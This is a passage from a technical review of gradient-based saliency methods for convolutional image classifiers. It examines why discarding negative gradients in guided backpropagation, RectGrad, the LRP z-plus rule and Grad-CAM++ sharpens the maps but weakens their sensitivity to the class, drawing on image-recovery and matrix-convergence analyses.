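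Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). They wanted to block the neurons that decrease the activation under study, which is the modern argument for positive propagation. They also needed a method that worked without max-pooling switches, which DeconvNet relies on, because their network had 12 convolutional layers and no max-pooling. Without switches, DeconvNet could still show what the first three layers had learned, but it failed to produce recognisable structure for higher layers. The researchers explain that a unit in a high layer responds to many variants of a pattern, so no single picture represents it, and the reconstruction has to draw on the particular image. Guided backpropagation links the reconstruction to that image through the record of which ReLUs were active.

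To compare the methods fairly, Springenberg and colleagues added max-pooling to the trained network, which gave DeconvNet its switches. Guided backpropagation still produced much clearer pictures for the highest layers. Because adding pooling after training might have put DeconvNet at a disadvantage, they repeated the comparison on a network that had used max-pooling from the start and got the same result. They judged both comparisons by eye, using a handful of images.

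In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues also judged guided backpropagation the sharpest of several methods they ran on VGG-16 with photos of an indigo bunting and a saxophone. Ayyar and colleagues, who used a ResNet-34 trained on architectural styles, call its map only "slightly sharper" than the plain gradient's. The implementation may matter too. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tests one version that changes the rule at every ReLU and another that changes it only in the convolutional layers.

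Part of the sharpness probably comes from preventing cancellation. Suppose two neighbouring pixels both feed one unit that raises the score and one that lowers it, and the gradients through these units are +5 and −4.8 at the first pixel and +5 and −5.3 at the second. The plain gradient adds them to get 0.2 at the first pixel and −0.3 at the second, which looks like speckle. Guided backpropagation blocks the gradient through the unit that lowers the score, so both pixels get 5 and the map is bright and even. However, 0.2 and −0.3 were the correct derivatives. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that neither DeconvNet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient.

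### RectGrad and the origin of noise

Kim and colleagues developed RectGrad (Rectified Gradient) from a theory about why plain gradient maps are noisy. They list three existing explanations. The noise may accurately show scattered pixels that the network uses. The network's ReLUs may make the gradient change abruptly between nearby images. Or the class score may have levelled off, so that important features have small gradients. Kim and colleagues instead attribute the noise to irrelevant features that the network doesn't filter out. Any feature with a positive value at a ReLU passes through, whether or not it helps with the classification, and the gradient then flows back to it.

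To test whether the noise in gradient maps is faithful, Kim and colleagues replaced the upper left corner of every 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 training image with the same 10-by-10 patch of random pixels. A patch that never varies can't help to tell the classes apart, and test accuracy hardly changed. The trained network's gradient maps were still nonzero on the patch. Kim and colleagues call such maps untruthful, which seems too strong, because a nonzero gradient means that changing the patch would change the score, and this was true of the network. But the experiment shows that the score can be sensitive to pixels that carry no information about the class.

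In a second experiment, they outlined the objects in 100 correctly classified images and deleted activations inside the network, either on the object or on the background. Deleting object activations reduced the correct class's lead much more than deleting background activations. Yet in the feature maps they inspected, the network seemed to keep background features about as often as object features. They left counting these features to future work.

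The noise also grows as the signal moves down towards the pixels. In Inception V4, a large ImageNet classifier, irrelevant regions had fairly small gradients in the high layers, but repeated multiplication amplified them. RectGrad therefore filters at every layer. It multiplies each unit's activation by the incoming signal and passes the signal only where this product exceeds a threshold τ. In the four-unit example, the products are −2, 0, 15 and 0. At the pixels, the method multiplies the signal by the input and sets negative results to zero. With τ = 0, this is guided backpropagation times the input. RectGrad is thus a stricter form of positive propagation, because it removes signals that raise the score only a little as well as those that lower it.

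Kim and colleagues set τ to the q-th percentile of the products in each layer. For photos of a cabbage butterfly, values of q between 20 and 80 gave about the same map, because most activations are zero and so τ stays near zero. Between 80 and 90, the maps showed the butterfly with some flowers and grass. Above 95, they showed mainly the spots on its wings. The researchers used q = 98 in most comparisons.

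The maps were incomprehensible at q = 0, but this is not clear evidence that negative signals ruin a map, because the threshold is then the lowest product in the layer. That is usually a negative number, so the zero products of inactive units exceed it as well. The four-unit example would give (0, 4, 5, −3), which includes two signals that the plain gradient blocks. A better test of the sign is a variant in which Kim and colleagues used the absolute value of the product in every layer except the last. Its maps often missed the distinctive parts of the object or highlighted the background, for example in pictures of a carton and a soup bowl. This supports dropping negative contributions, although the maps were again judged only by eye.

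They also ran the ROAR retraining test, which here replaces the most salient pixels with a constant, and a companion called KAR, which replaces the least salient ones. Lower scores are better on both:

| Method | ROAR | KAR |
|---|---|---|
| RectGrad | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |
| Gradient times input | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.5504 | 0.4270 |
| Random order of pixels | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
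| Plain gradient | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |

Guided backpropagation did slightly better than the plain gradient, which was no better than chance. The most informative comparison is between RectGrad and gradient times input, since both multiply by the input but only RectGrad filters signals during backpropagation. They are almost tied on ROAR. RectGrad's large lead on KAR suggests that filtering mainly helps identify pixels the network doesn't need. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discarding negative signals, because RectGrad also discards weak positive ones.

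Kim and colleagues also claim that RectGrad remains sensitive to the class. They accept a proof by Nie, Zhang and Patel that DeconvNet and guided backpropagation partly recover the input image instead of explaining the decision. But they argue that the proof's assumptions don't hold for RectGrad, because the proof relies on Gaussian distributions, whereas the product of activation and gradient isn't Gaussian, and RectGrad's threshold varies from layer to layer. This only shows that the proof doesn't cover RectGrad, which could still be insensitive to the class for another reason.

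Kim and colleagues' direct evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for a person to see but enough to change the predicted class. A method that only redraws the image should give nearly the same map before and after the change. RectGrad's maps changed a lot, and they found that only its maps matched the new labels, though in some cases no method's map changed much. They conclude that RectGrad is at least as class-sensitive as the alternatives. But an adversarial perturbation also changes which ReLUs are active, so a map may change even if the choice of logit has little influence on it. Comparing the maps for two classes in the same unaltered image would have separated these effects.

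### The z-plus rule

Another family of methods gets rid of negative contributions at the connections between units rather than at the ReLUs. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, so that the total stays the same. Each unit j divides its relevance $R_j$ among the units i that feed it. The αβ version of LRP, as Ayyar and colleagues give it, handles positive and negative contributions separately:

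$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_q (a_q w_{qj})^+} - \beta \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^-}{\sum_q (a_q w_{qj})^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha = \beta + 1$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection from i to j, and the superscripts keep only the positive or only the negative part. With α = 1 and β = 0 the second term disappears. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so the sign of a contribution is the sign of its weight, and the formula becomes the z-plus rule:

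$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_q a_q w_{qj}^+}\, R_j$$

Suppose a unit has inputs 2, 1 and 3 with weights 1, 2 and −1. The contributions are 2, 2 and −3, which sum to 1. The z-plus rule gives half the relevance to each of the first two inputs and none to the third. A signed rule that divides each contribution by the total gives shares of 2, 2 and −3. If the third input rises to 3.9, the total falls to 0.1 and the signed shares jump to 20, 20 and −39, while the z-plus shares stay at one half, one half and zero. This stability is a practical argument for the z-plus rule. It also means that the third input has no influence on how the unit divides its relevance, even when it almost cancels the other two contributions.

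Excitation backpropagation uses the same formula but interprets it as a probability. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* describes a random process that starts at the chosen class and moves down one layer at a time. At each step it picks a "winner" among the units below, with probability proportional to activation times positive weight. Inhibitory connections, which have negative weights, are never followed. A unit's relevance is the probability that the process passes through it. A single backward pass computes all these probabilities without simulating the process.

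Deep Taylor decomposition provides a third derivation. It approximates the relevance of unit j by a first-order expansion around a reference point where the unit is just switched off, and the choice of reference point determines the rule. To obtain z-plus, leave the inputs with negative weights alone and shrink those with positive weights by a common fraction t until the total input is zero. Ignoring the bias, this happens at

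$$t = \frac{\sum_q a_q w_{qj}}{\sum_q a_q w_{qj}^+}$$

The contribution of the i-th input has then fallen by $t\,a_i w_{ij}^+$. The z-plus shares are therefore proportional to how much each supporting input's contribution had to fall for the unit's output to reach zero. Other reference points lead to other rules, including signed ones, so the derivation shows that ignoring inhibition is a consistent choice, but not the only one.

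The developers of excitation backpropagation added a contrastive version to make the maps more discriminative. *Excitation Backprop for RNNs* (2017) explains that this version uses subtraction to cancel the winners that different classes have in common. Positive weights alone evidently leave many of these shared winners in the map.

### Positive aggregation in Grad-CAM++

Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients at only one layer, when it computes the channel weights. Chattopadhyay and colleagues give the usual reason, that positive gradients indicate features that raise the score. But they set out to solve a different problem, that Grad-CAM's weights depend on how much of the image a pattern covers. In their example, three channels respond to parts of the same object in a grid of 80 cells. They are active in 15, 4 and 2 cells, with an activation and a derivative of 1 in each. Grad-CAM averages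 over all 80 cells, so the weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The smaller patterns therefore fade from the map, as could the smaller of two dogs in an image.

Grad-CAM++ replaces the average with a weighted sum of positive gradients:

$$w^c_k = \sum_{i,j} \alpha^{kc}_{ij}\, \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right)$$

To find the coefficients α, Chattopadhyay and colleagues require that the weights reproduce the class score as they do in CAM, so that $Y^c = \sum_k w^c_k \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$. They drop the ReLU for the derivation and differentiate both sides with respect to a single activation $A^k_{ij}$. Write Y′, Y″ and Y‴ for the first three derivatives of the score with respect to that activation, and T for the channel's total activation. The first differentiation gives

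$$Y' = \sum_{a,b} \alpha^{kc}_{ab}\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ab}} + T\,\alpha^{kc}_{ij}\,Y''$$

and the second gives

$$Y'' = 2\,\alpha^{kc}_{ij}\,Y'' + T\,\alpha^{kc}_{ij}\,Y''' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \alpha^{kc}_{ij} = \frac{Y''}{2Y'' + T\,Y'''}$$

A network of ReLUs is piecewise linear, so the second and third derivatives of its logit are zero and the fraction would be 0/0. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore define the score as the exponential of the logit, $Y^c = \exp(S_c)$. With g for the derivative of the logit, Y″ equals $\exp(S_c)\,g^2$ and Y‴ equals $\exp(S_c)\,g^3$. The exponentials cancel:

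$$\alpha^{kc}_{ij} = \frac{g^2}{2g^2 + T g^3} = \frac{1}{2 + Tg}$$

Where g is zero, the method sets α to zero. The final map is again a weighted sum of channels followed by a ReLU. In the three-channel example, the new weights are 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4, or about 0.88, 0.67 and 0.5, leaving out the common factor $\exp(S_c)$. The small patterns are now closer in strength to the large one.

On masked images, Grad-CAM++ lost less of the network's confidence than Grad-CAM on all three networks that the researchers tried. AlexNet is an older classifier that, like VGG-16, ends in fully connected layers. The figures are average drops in percent, where lower is better:

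| Network | ImageNet, Grad-CAM++ | ImageNet, Grad-CAM | VOC 2007, Grad-CAM++ | VOC 2007, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 62.75 | 82.86 | 29.16 | 45.82 |
| VGG-16 | 36.84 | 46.56 | 19.53 | 28.54 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.90 | 30.36 | 16.19 | 20.86 |

The advantage is largest on AlexNet and smallest on ResNet-50. One possible reason is that Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients, so in AlexNet and VGG-16 a useful channel's positive gradients can be cancelled by its negative ones. This can't happen in ResNet-50's last layer, where each channel has the same gradient at every position.

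To check that the positive restriction matters, Chattopadhyay and colleagues removed the ReLU from the weights and repeated the test with VGG-16 on the 2,510 validation images of VOC 2007. The last column of the table gives the percentage of images on which a method preserved more confidence than Grad-CAM:

| Method | Average drop (lower is better) | Increase in confidence (higher is better) | Wins against Grad-CAM |
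|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 19.53% | 18.96% | 61.47% |
| Grad-CAM++ with all gradients | 32.43% | 19.12% | 26.09% |
| Grad-CAM | 28.54% | 21.43% | – |

Without the restriction to positive gradients, Grad-CAM++ did worse than Grad-CAM on every measure. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that positive gradients are critical. Removing the restriction had a large effect on average drop but hardly changed the share of images with increased confidence. Grad-CAM also uses all gradients, so negative gradients can't be the whole explanation for why the unrestricted version did worse.

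The formula for α suggests another problem with the ablation. The total activation T is never negative, so for a positive gradient the denominator 2 + Tg is at least 2, and α lies between 0 and one half. For a negative gradient, the denominator can come close to zero, which makes α very large. It can also drop below zero, which makes α negative, so that the negative gradient counts in favour of the class. The ReLU normally removes these cases. Removing the ReLU both lets in negative gradients and gives them unstable coefficients, so the ablation doesn't measure the effect of the sign alone.

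### A simpler method with nearly the same maps

Lerma and Lucas found several mistakes in the derivation. Requiring the weights to reproduce the score gives only one equation per class, but every position in every channel has its own unknown coefficient, about 100,000 in VGG-16's last convolutional layer. Infinitely many solutions exist, and differentiating can't select one. The derivation also treats the coefficients as constants even though they depend on the activations. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving αx = x² for α by differentiating both sides, which gives α = 2x when the answer is α = x. Even for constant coefficients, the first derivative is wrong because it leaves out a sum over the other channels and the mixed second derivatives.

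The resulting coefficients may not satisfy the equation they were derived from. Adding a linear function of the activations to the score changes the equation but not the second and third derivatives, so the formula gives the same α for the original and modified scores. The exponential is also arbitrary, since any positive constant λ in $\exp(\lambda S_c)$ would work equally well and would change the denominator to 2 + λTg. Because Chattopadhyay and colleagues drop the ReLU before they differentiate, even a correct derivation would not justify keeping only positive gradients.

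Because a badly derived formula can still work, Lerma and Lucas looked at the values it produces. For a sample image in VGG-16, most values of Tg lay between −0.2 and 0.15, which is small compared with 2, and the coefficients ranged from about 0.48 to 0.53. Over 10,000 images from ImageNetV2, a newer test set for ImageNet classifiers, the coefficients again clustered around one half, apart from a few outliers as extreme as −1.4 million and 560,000. Given the formula, these outliers must come from negative gradients, which the ReLU discards.

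If α is always about one half, it has no effect on the map, because software rescales the map to a fixed range anyway. What remains is Grad-CAM with negative gradients set to zero before averaging, which Lerma and Lucas call Grad-CAM⁺:

$$w^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right)$$

This also undoes the correction for small patterns. In the three-channel example, Tg was 15, 4 and 2, large enough for the coefficients to even out the weights. When Tg is near zero, the weights are again proportional to the area, as in Grad-CAM.

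Lerma and Lucas then compared the three methods on the 4,219 ImageNetV2 images for which VGG-16 gave the correct class a probability above 0.5. They masked each image with its map, as in the average-drop test, and recorded the probability of the class. The relative performance of two methods is the ratio of these probabilities, averaged over the images with a geometric mean. A value of 1.16 means that the first method retained 16% more probability than the second:

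| Methods compared | Maps from gradients of the logit | Maps from gradients of the softmax probability |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ vs Grad-CAM | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Grad-CAM⁺ vs Grad-CAM | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM++ vs Grad-CAM⁺ | 1.06 | 1.01 |

The middle row isolates the effect of gradient sign better than the earlier ablation, because Grad-CAM⁺ and Grad-CAM differ only in how they treat negative gradients. On a logarithmic scale, discarding negative gradients accounts for over 90% of Grad-CAM++'s advantage when the gradients come from the softmax probability, and about 70% when they come from the logit.

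The results vary widely between images. For Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM with logit gradients, ratios within one standard deviation of the mean run from about 0.65 to 2.3. Discarding negative gradients helps on average, but on many images it retains less confidence.

Lerma and Lucas also found software that computes Grad-CAM⁺ under the name "Grad-CAM". A comparison with Grad-CAM therefore depends on which implementation the researchers used.

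### Retained confidence and visual clarity

Most of the numerical evidence for positive aggregation comes from these confidence tests, which favour maps that cover more of the image. To control for this, Chattopadhyay and colleagues kept the same fraction of pixels from each method's map and repeated the test at many fractions. Grad-CAM++ retained at least as much confidence as Grad-CAM at all of them, so a larger map is not the only reason for its better scores. But these tests used the class the network had predicted, so they don't measure how well a map separates that class from others. A region that preserves confidence in "dog" may also be bright on the map for "cat".

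The rest of the evidence is about how the maps look to people. Chattopadhyay and colleagues showed 13 people with no background in machine learning the Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps for 250 ImageNet images, and asked which better described the object. Each image was worth one point, split according to the votes. Grad-CAM++ received 109.69 points, Grad-CAM received 56.08, and the answer "same" received 84.23. The images came from five classes that the network recognises especially well, and the participants knew the name of the class. They could judge whether a map covered the whole object, but not whether the network had used all of it.

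Neither kind of test compares the maps for two classes in the same photo. Chattopadhyay and colleagues wrote that they hoped to study images with several classes in more detail later.

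## The case for keeping negative gradients

A negative gradient can be part of the evidence *for* a class. Suppose a unit that responds to whiskers lowers the activation of a unit that responds to dog muzzles, with derivative −2, and the muzzle unit lowers the "cat" score, with derivative −3. By the chain rule, the whisker unit raises the "cat" score along this path, with derivative (−2) × (−3) = 6. Guided backpropagation stops the negative signal at the muzzle unit, so the whisker unit receives none of this positive gradient. The z-plus rule ignores both connections. Positive propagation therefore removes some of the evidence for the class along with the evidence against it.

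Critics of positive propagation make a stronger claim, that suppressing negative values at every layer leaves the class with almost no influence on the map. They have one theory for guided backpropagation and DeconvNet, which clip the signal at the ReLUs, and another for the z-plus rule, which drops negative weights. Neither theory covers Grad-CAM++ and other forms of positive aggregation, because they discard negative values at only one layer. Objections to these methods concern how contributions add up to the score and what the sign of a gradient means.

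### Guided backpropagation as image recovery

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, began with a photo of a tabby cat and a trained VGG-16. The plain gradient map changed greatly from one logit to another, while the maps from guided backpropagation and DeconvNet stayed almost the same. To find out why, they analysed a network that has learned nothing. It has one convolutional layer with N random filters, a ReLU and a fully connected layer with random weights. All weights are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. Write $u_j$ for the j-th patch of the image, $w_i$ for the i-th filter and $v^c_{ij}$ for the weight from filter i at patch j to the logit of class c:

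$$S_c = \sum_{i,j} v^c_{ij}\,\max(w_i^T u_j,\,0)$$

Guided backpropagation sends each patch the sum of the filters that were active on it, weighted by the positive output weights:

$$g_j = \sum_i \max(v^c_{ij},0)\;\mathbb{1}[w_i^T u_j>0]\;w_i$$

With many filters, this sum is close to N times its expected value. The two kinds of weight are independent, so the expectation splits into a product:

$$\frac{g_j}{N} \approx \mathbb{E}[\max(v,0)]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}[w^T u_j>0]\,w\big] = \frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{u_j}{\lVert u_j\rVert}$$

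Discarding negative gradients makes the result for each image patch point in the direction of that patch, because the active filters all lie on the same side as the patch and their components in other directions average out. The class affects this result only through the output weights, and the average of the positive weights is the same for every class. Reassembling the overlapping patches therefore gives approximately the input image, whichever logit the user chose.

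A two-pixel example shows the mechanism. Suppose the patch (1, 0) activates the filters (1, 1) and (1, −1). For a logit with output weights +1 and −1, the plain gradient is (0, 2) and guided backpropagation gives (1, 1). For a logit with weights −1 and +1, the results are (0, −2) and (1, −1). The two plain gradients are exact opposites, but the two guided results share the component along the patch. With hundreds of filters, that shared component makes up nearly all of each guided result.

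The plain gradient keeps the signs of the output weights, so the weights average to zero and the term that reproduces the patch disappears. Nie and colleagues prove that the map is then approximately Gaussian noise. Noise is the correct result for this network because its derivatives are random. Guided backpropagation doesn't recover the patches perfectly even with unlimited filters, because the formula divides each patch by its length. The proof assumes all patches have about the same length, but in a real photo the division would make faint patches stand out more.

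Keeping the average error below ε takes at most about p/ε² filters, up to minor factors, where p is the number of weights in a filter. A 3 by 3 filter over three colours has 27 weights, so an error of 0.1 takes a few thousand filters at most. A unit connected to an entire 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 weights, and the same formula gives a limit of about 15 million units. Local connections are therefore essential to the effect. In the experiments of Nie and colleagues, a random convolutional layer with 256 filters produced a recognisable cat, while a random fully connected layer with 4,096 units produced noise. After they shrank the image to 64 by 64 pixels, even 70,000 fully connected units gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters.

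DeconvNet doesn't check which filters were active, so in the random network its filters average to zero and the map is noise. Max-pooling restores most of this check, because the position stored in a switch is nearly always one where the filter was active. When the researchers added max-pooling to the random network, the DeconvNet map changed from noise into a recognisable picture. The switches don't reproduce the check exactly, because a pooling window may contain several active positions or none, which may explain the odd textures in DeconvNet maps.

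The same argument applies to deep random networks, where Nie and colleagues show that the signal reaching the first layer still resembles independent draws with mean zero. When all the weights in VGG-16 were random, both methods reproduced even fine details of the photo.

The theory is less secure for trained networks. Trained filters in the first layer respond mostly to edges, so patches without edges activate few of them and drop out of the map. Higher layers remove further patches. This explains why the recovery is only partial, but not why it is the same for every class. To explain the sameness, Nie and colleagues argue that the modified gradient is nearly identical for every unit in the first fully connected layer, so any mixture of these units gives the same picture. As evidence, they report that the incoming weights of two randomly picked units had similar histograms. But two units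 can have the same histogram even if their large weights are on completely different inputs.

The experiments on the trained VGG-16 are more convincing than this step of the argument. For 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues measured the distance between the maps for two random logits. It was much smaller for guided backpropagation and DeconvNet than for the plain gradient. The same was true with random weights, where the logits have no meaning, so a large distance does not prove that plain gradients contain useful information about the class. The small distance for guided backpropagation does show that its maps contain little such information.

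They also built partly trained versions of VGG-16. As more convolutional layers received their trained weights, the guided map showed less of the background. From the last block of convolutions onwards, training the remaining layers hardly changed the map. The trained convolutional layers determine which patches remain visible, so a guided map does reflect something the network has learned. The fully connected layers, which turn shared features into class scores, have almost no effect on it.

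### How products of positive matrices converge

The z-plus rule divides the relevance of each unit among its inputs in fixed shares. For a given image, this is a linear operation, and Sixt and colleagues analysed it as a product of matrices. Layer l multiplies the signal by a matrix $Z_l^+$ that contains the shares, none of them negative. The finished map is

$$r_0 = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+\, r_n$$

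where $r_n$ holds the score of the chosen class and zeros elsewhere. Their theorem concerns a sequence of non-negative matrices $A_1, A_2, \dots$ that approaches a limit. If no column of the limit is zero and no two of its columns are orthogonal, the product converges to a matrix of rank one:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty} A_i = c\,\gamma^T$$

Such a matrix turns every signal into a multiple of the same pattern c. Software rescales the map before displaying it, so changing the class can at most flip the sign of the whole displayed map.

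The proof has a geometric interpretation. The columns of the first matrix, $A_1$, have no negative entries, so they all point into the same corner of space, and their positive mixtures form a cone. Each column of $A_1A_2$ is such a mixture, so it lies inside this cone. The columns of $A_1A_2$ form a narrower cone that contains the columns of $A_1A_2A_3$, and the cone keeps narrowing with each further matrix until only a single direction is left.

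Take a network with two units per layer in which every layer multiplies the signal by

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3\\ 0.3 & 0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

One class starts with the vector (1, 0) and another with (0, 1), which have nothing in common:

| Layers passed | Signal for the first class | Signal for the second class | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.300, 0.700) | 0.724 |
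| 2 | (0.580, 0.420) | (0.420, 0.580) | 0.950 |
| 3 | (0.532, 0.468) | (0.468, 0.532) | 0.992 |
| 5 | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 0.9998 |

The difference between the two signals shrinks to 40% of its size at each layer, so about 1% is left after five layers.

Negative entries can prevent this, but they don't always. If the upper 0.3 becomes −0.3, the matrix rotates and shortens every vector, and the two signals stay at right angles through any number of layers. If both 0.3s become negative, the signals after five layers are (0.505, −0.495) and (−0.495, 0.505), which are almost the same pattern with opposite signs. Similarly, the αβ version of LRP with α = 2 and β = 1 includes negative contributions, but its maps still converge. With α = 5 and β = 4, Sixt and colleagues found weaker convergence on VGG-16, but the maps were noisier.

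The theorem describes an infinite product, while VGG-16 has only 16 layers with weights. Sixt and colleagues therefore simulated random matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers. Products of the non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications all columns had the same direction to within rounding error.

Real networks behaved much the same. On VGG-16, the researchers used the z-plus rule to explain both "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for the same photo and scaled each map to run from 0 to 1. The L1 norm of the difference between the maps, which is based on absolute differences, was just 0.000371. In the random-logit test, maps from several methods hardly changed, including those from the z-plus rule, guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and RectGrad. The methods split the same way on ResNet-50. Even on a small six-layer network, random signals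 under the z-plus rule reached a median cosine similarity above 0.999999. The plain gradient doesn't converge this way.

The theorem doesn't explain the results for guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and RectGrad, because these methods clip the signal itself, which makes their backward pass nonlinear. For these methods, Sixt and colleagues refer to the image-recovery theory instead.

Convolutional layers converge more slowly than fully connected ones. In a fully connected layer, the signal from any unit can reach every unit below. A 1 by 1 convolution mixes the channels at each position but sends nothing from one position to another. In its matrix form, the columns for different positions are orthogonal, a case the theorem excludes. The mixture of channels at each position converges, but its strength can still differ between positions. Convolutions with 3 by 3 filters overlap and gradually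 spread the signal to neighboring positions. On ResNet-50's last grid of 7 by 7 cells, a few such layers are enough to connect most positions, so the signal converges considerably across the whole map.

Sixt and colleagues tested a composite version of LRP that uses a signed rule in the fully connected layers and the αβ rule in the convolutions. On VGG-16, randomising the network's weights mostly changed the brightness of whole regions in the maps, while the fine structure inside those regions stayed the same. The detail that makes such a map look sharp therefore depends least on the class. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the composite rule did not prevent convergence across the map.

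### Adding up contributions at a single layer

Positive aggregation avoids these chains, but it leaves out part of the score. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, treats the positions of a layer's grid as players in a cooperative game whose payoff is the class score. A player's Shapley value is the amount by which it changes the payoff when it joins, averaged over all orders in which the players could join. Cai approximates the score by a linear function around the actual activations. Position (i, j) then adds the same amount in every order:

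$$\phi_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

Negative terms belong in this sum. If a method sets negative weights to zero, as in the earlier example with fur and muzzles, the values no longer add up to the score. Cai argues that in Grad-CAM++ and similar methods, the ability to locate objects is mistaken for the ability to explain a decision. This objection is sound if the map is supposed to divide up the score, but weaker if the goal is only to see which features support the class.

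A more awkward problem is that the sign of a logit's gradient is itself partly arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function g of the input to every logit. The softmax cancels it:

$$\frac{\exp(S_c+g)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j+g)} = \frac{e^{g}\exp(S_c)}{e^{g}\sum_j \exp(S_j)} = P_c$$

The altered network gives every image the same probabilities as before, but the derivative of each logit with respect to an activation a changes:

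$$\frac{\partial (S_c+g)}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a} + \frac{\partial g}{\partial a}$$

Suppose a channel with activation *a* has derivative −1 for "cat" and −3 for "dog". Adding 2*a* to all logits changes these derivatives to +1 and −1. A method that zeroes negative gradients therefore deletes the channel from the original network's "cat" map but keeps it in the altered network's, although both networks always make the same decisions. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem with a modified network. Grad-CAM produces wrong heat maps from this network's logits, while the maps computed from its softmax output stay the same.

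That demonstration shows that keeping the signs doesn't solve the problem, since Grad-CAM keeps them when it sums over channels. But signed gradients at least preserve the difference between two classes' derivatives, which has a definite meaning. The derivative for "cat" minus the derivative for "dog" is 2 in both networks. After clipping, the difference is 0 in the original network and 1 in the altered one, and nobody could recover the true value from the two clipped maps.

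Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, apply the same reasoning to CAM. Add a constant δ to the weight of channel k for every class. Each logit then rises by δ times the channel's average activation, so the probabilities don't change. The map does:

$$M'_c(i,j) = M_c(i,j) + \delta\,A^k_{ij}$$

A positive δ brightens every place the channel is active. A sufficiently negative δ turns supporting channels into opposing ones, an effect Oh and Noh call sign collapse.

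Ordinary training limits this freedom. The derivatives of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits sum to zero over the classes, so gradient descent on this loss never changes a channel's average last-layer weight over all classes. The common penalty on large weights pulls that average towards zero. A negative weight then roughly means that the channel supports the class less than it supports the average class. This interpretation is usable, but on a photo of a cat and a dog the relevant comparison is with "dog" rather than with the average of 1,000 classes.

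Srinivas and Fleuret offer another explanation of why logit gradients look meaningful even though they could be arbitrary. Logits can also serve as an implicit model of what images of each class look like. They trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos, to match this model to the real images. Its gradient maps became more structured, but its accuracy fell from 78.01% to 72.20%. A clear gradient map for a cat may therefore partly reflect the network's model of what cats look like rather than how it distinguishes cats from dogs.

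Oh and Noh's remedy is a second output layer that decides separately for each class whether it is present. It uses the sigmoid function, which turns a single logit into a probability without reference to the others, so adding a constant to the logits now changes the output. The original layer still picks the class, and the new one supplies the map. Surprisingly, Oh and Noh then set the negative weights to zero, and they tested how much this matters. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet pictures on which the box drawn from the map for the correct class had an intersection over union of at least 0.5 with the annotated box:

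| Network and method | Original output layer | Sigmoid layer, signed weights | Sigmoid layer, negative weights zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CAM | 59.54 | 53.92 | 59.57 |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 49.02 | 56.90 | 59.43 |
| ResNet-50, CAM | 60.80 | 50.22 | 62.68 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 55.28 | 54.60 | 53.61 |

Zeroing the negative weights helped in three of the four cases. Without zeroing, the sigmoid layer did worse than the original layer in two of those three, so restoring the meaning of the signs and then using them evidently doesn't produce good boxes. The likely reason is that a channel that responds to part of a cat may have a negative weight for "Persian cat" because other breeds share that part, so the signed sum darkens it. However, most of these pictures show one object, so the test doesn't reveal whether maps made with the negative weights zeroed would also highlight a dog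 next to the cat.

### Bringing the opposing evidence back

DeepLIFT keeps both signs throughout the backward pass. It compares the image with a reference input, such as a blank or blurred picture, and explains the difference between the two scores. At each layer, it carries positive and negative relevance in separate vectors. Sixt and colleagues give its rule for the positive part in a linear layer with weight matrix W as

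$$r^+_l = M_{>0}\odot\big(W^{+T} r^+_{l+1} + W^{-T} r^-_{l+1}\big)$$

Here $W^+$ and $W^-$ hold the positive and negative weights, and $M_{>0}$ selects the units whose activation is higher than it is for the reference. The last term multiplies negative relevance by negative weights, which gives a positive result. This term represents the path from the whiskers through the muzzle unit, which now counts in favour of "cat".

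DeepLIFT was the only modified propagation rule in the study whose signals did not converge. To check whether the mixing of signs was the reason, Sixt and colleagues changed the rule so that positive relevance passed only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative ones. The modified version converged, as the theorem predicts. This is the most direct evidence that the exchange between positive and negative signals preserves information about the class, and that carrying a separate negative signal isn't enough.

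Contrastive excitation backpropagation makes a much smaller change. It keeps the z-plus rule everywhere except in the last fully connected layer, where it uses

$$r = \big(Z^+ - N^+\big)\,m_c$$

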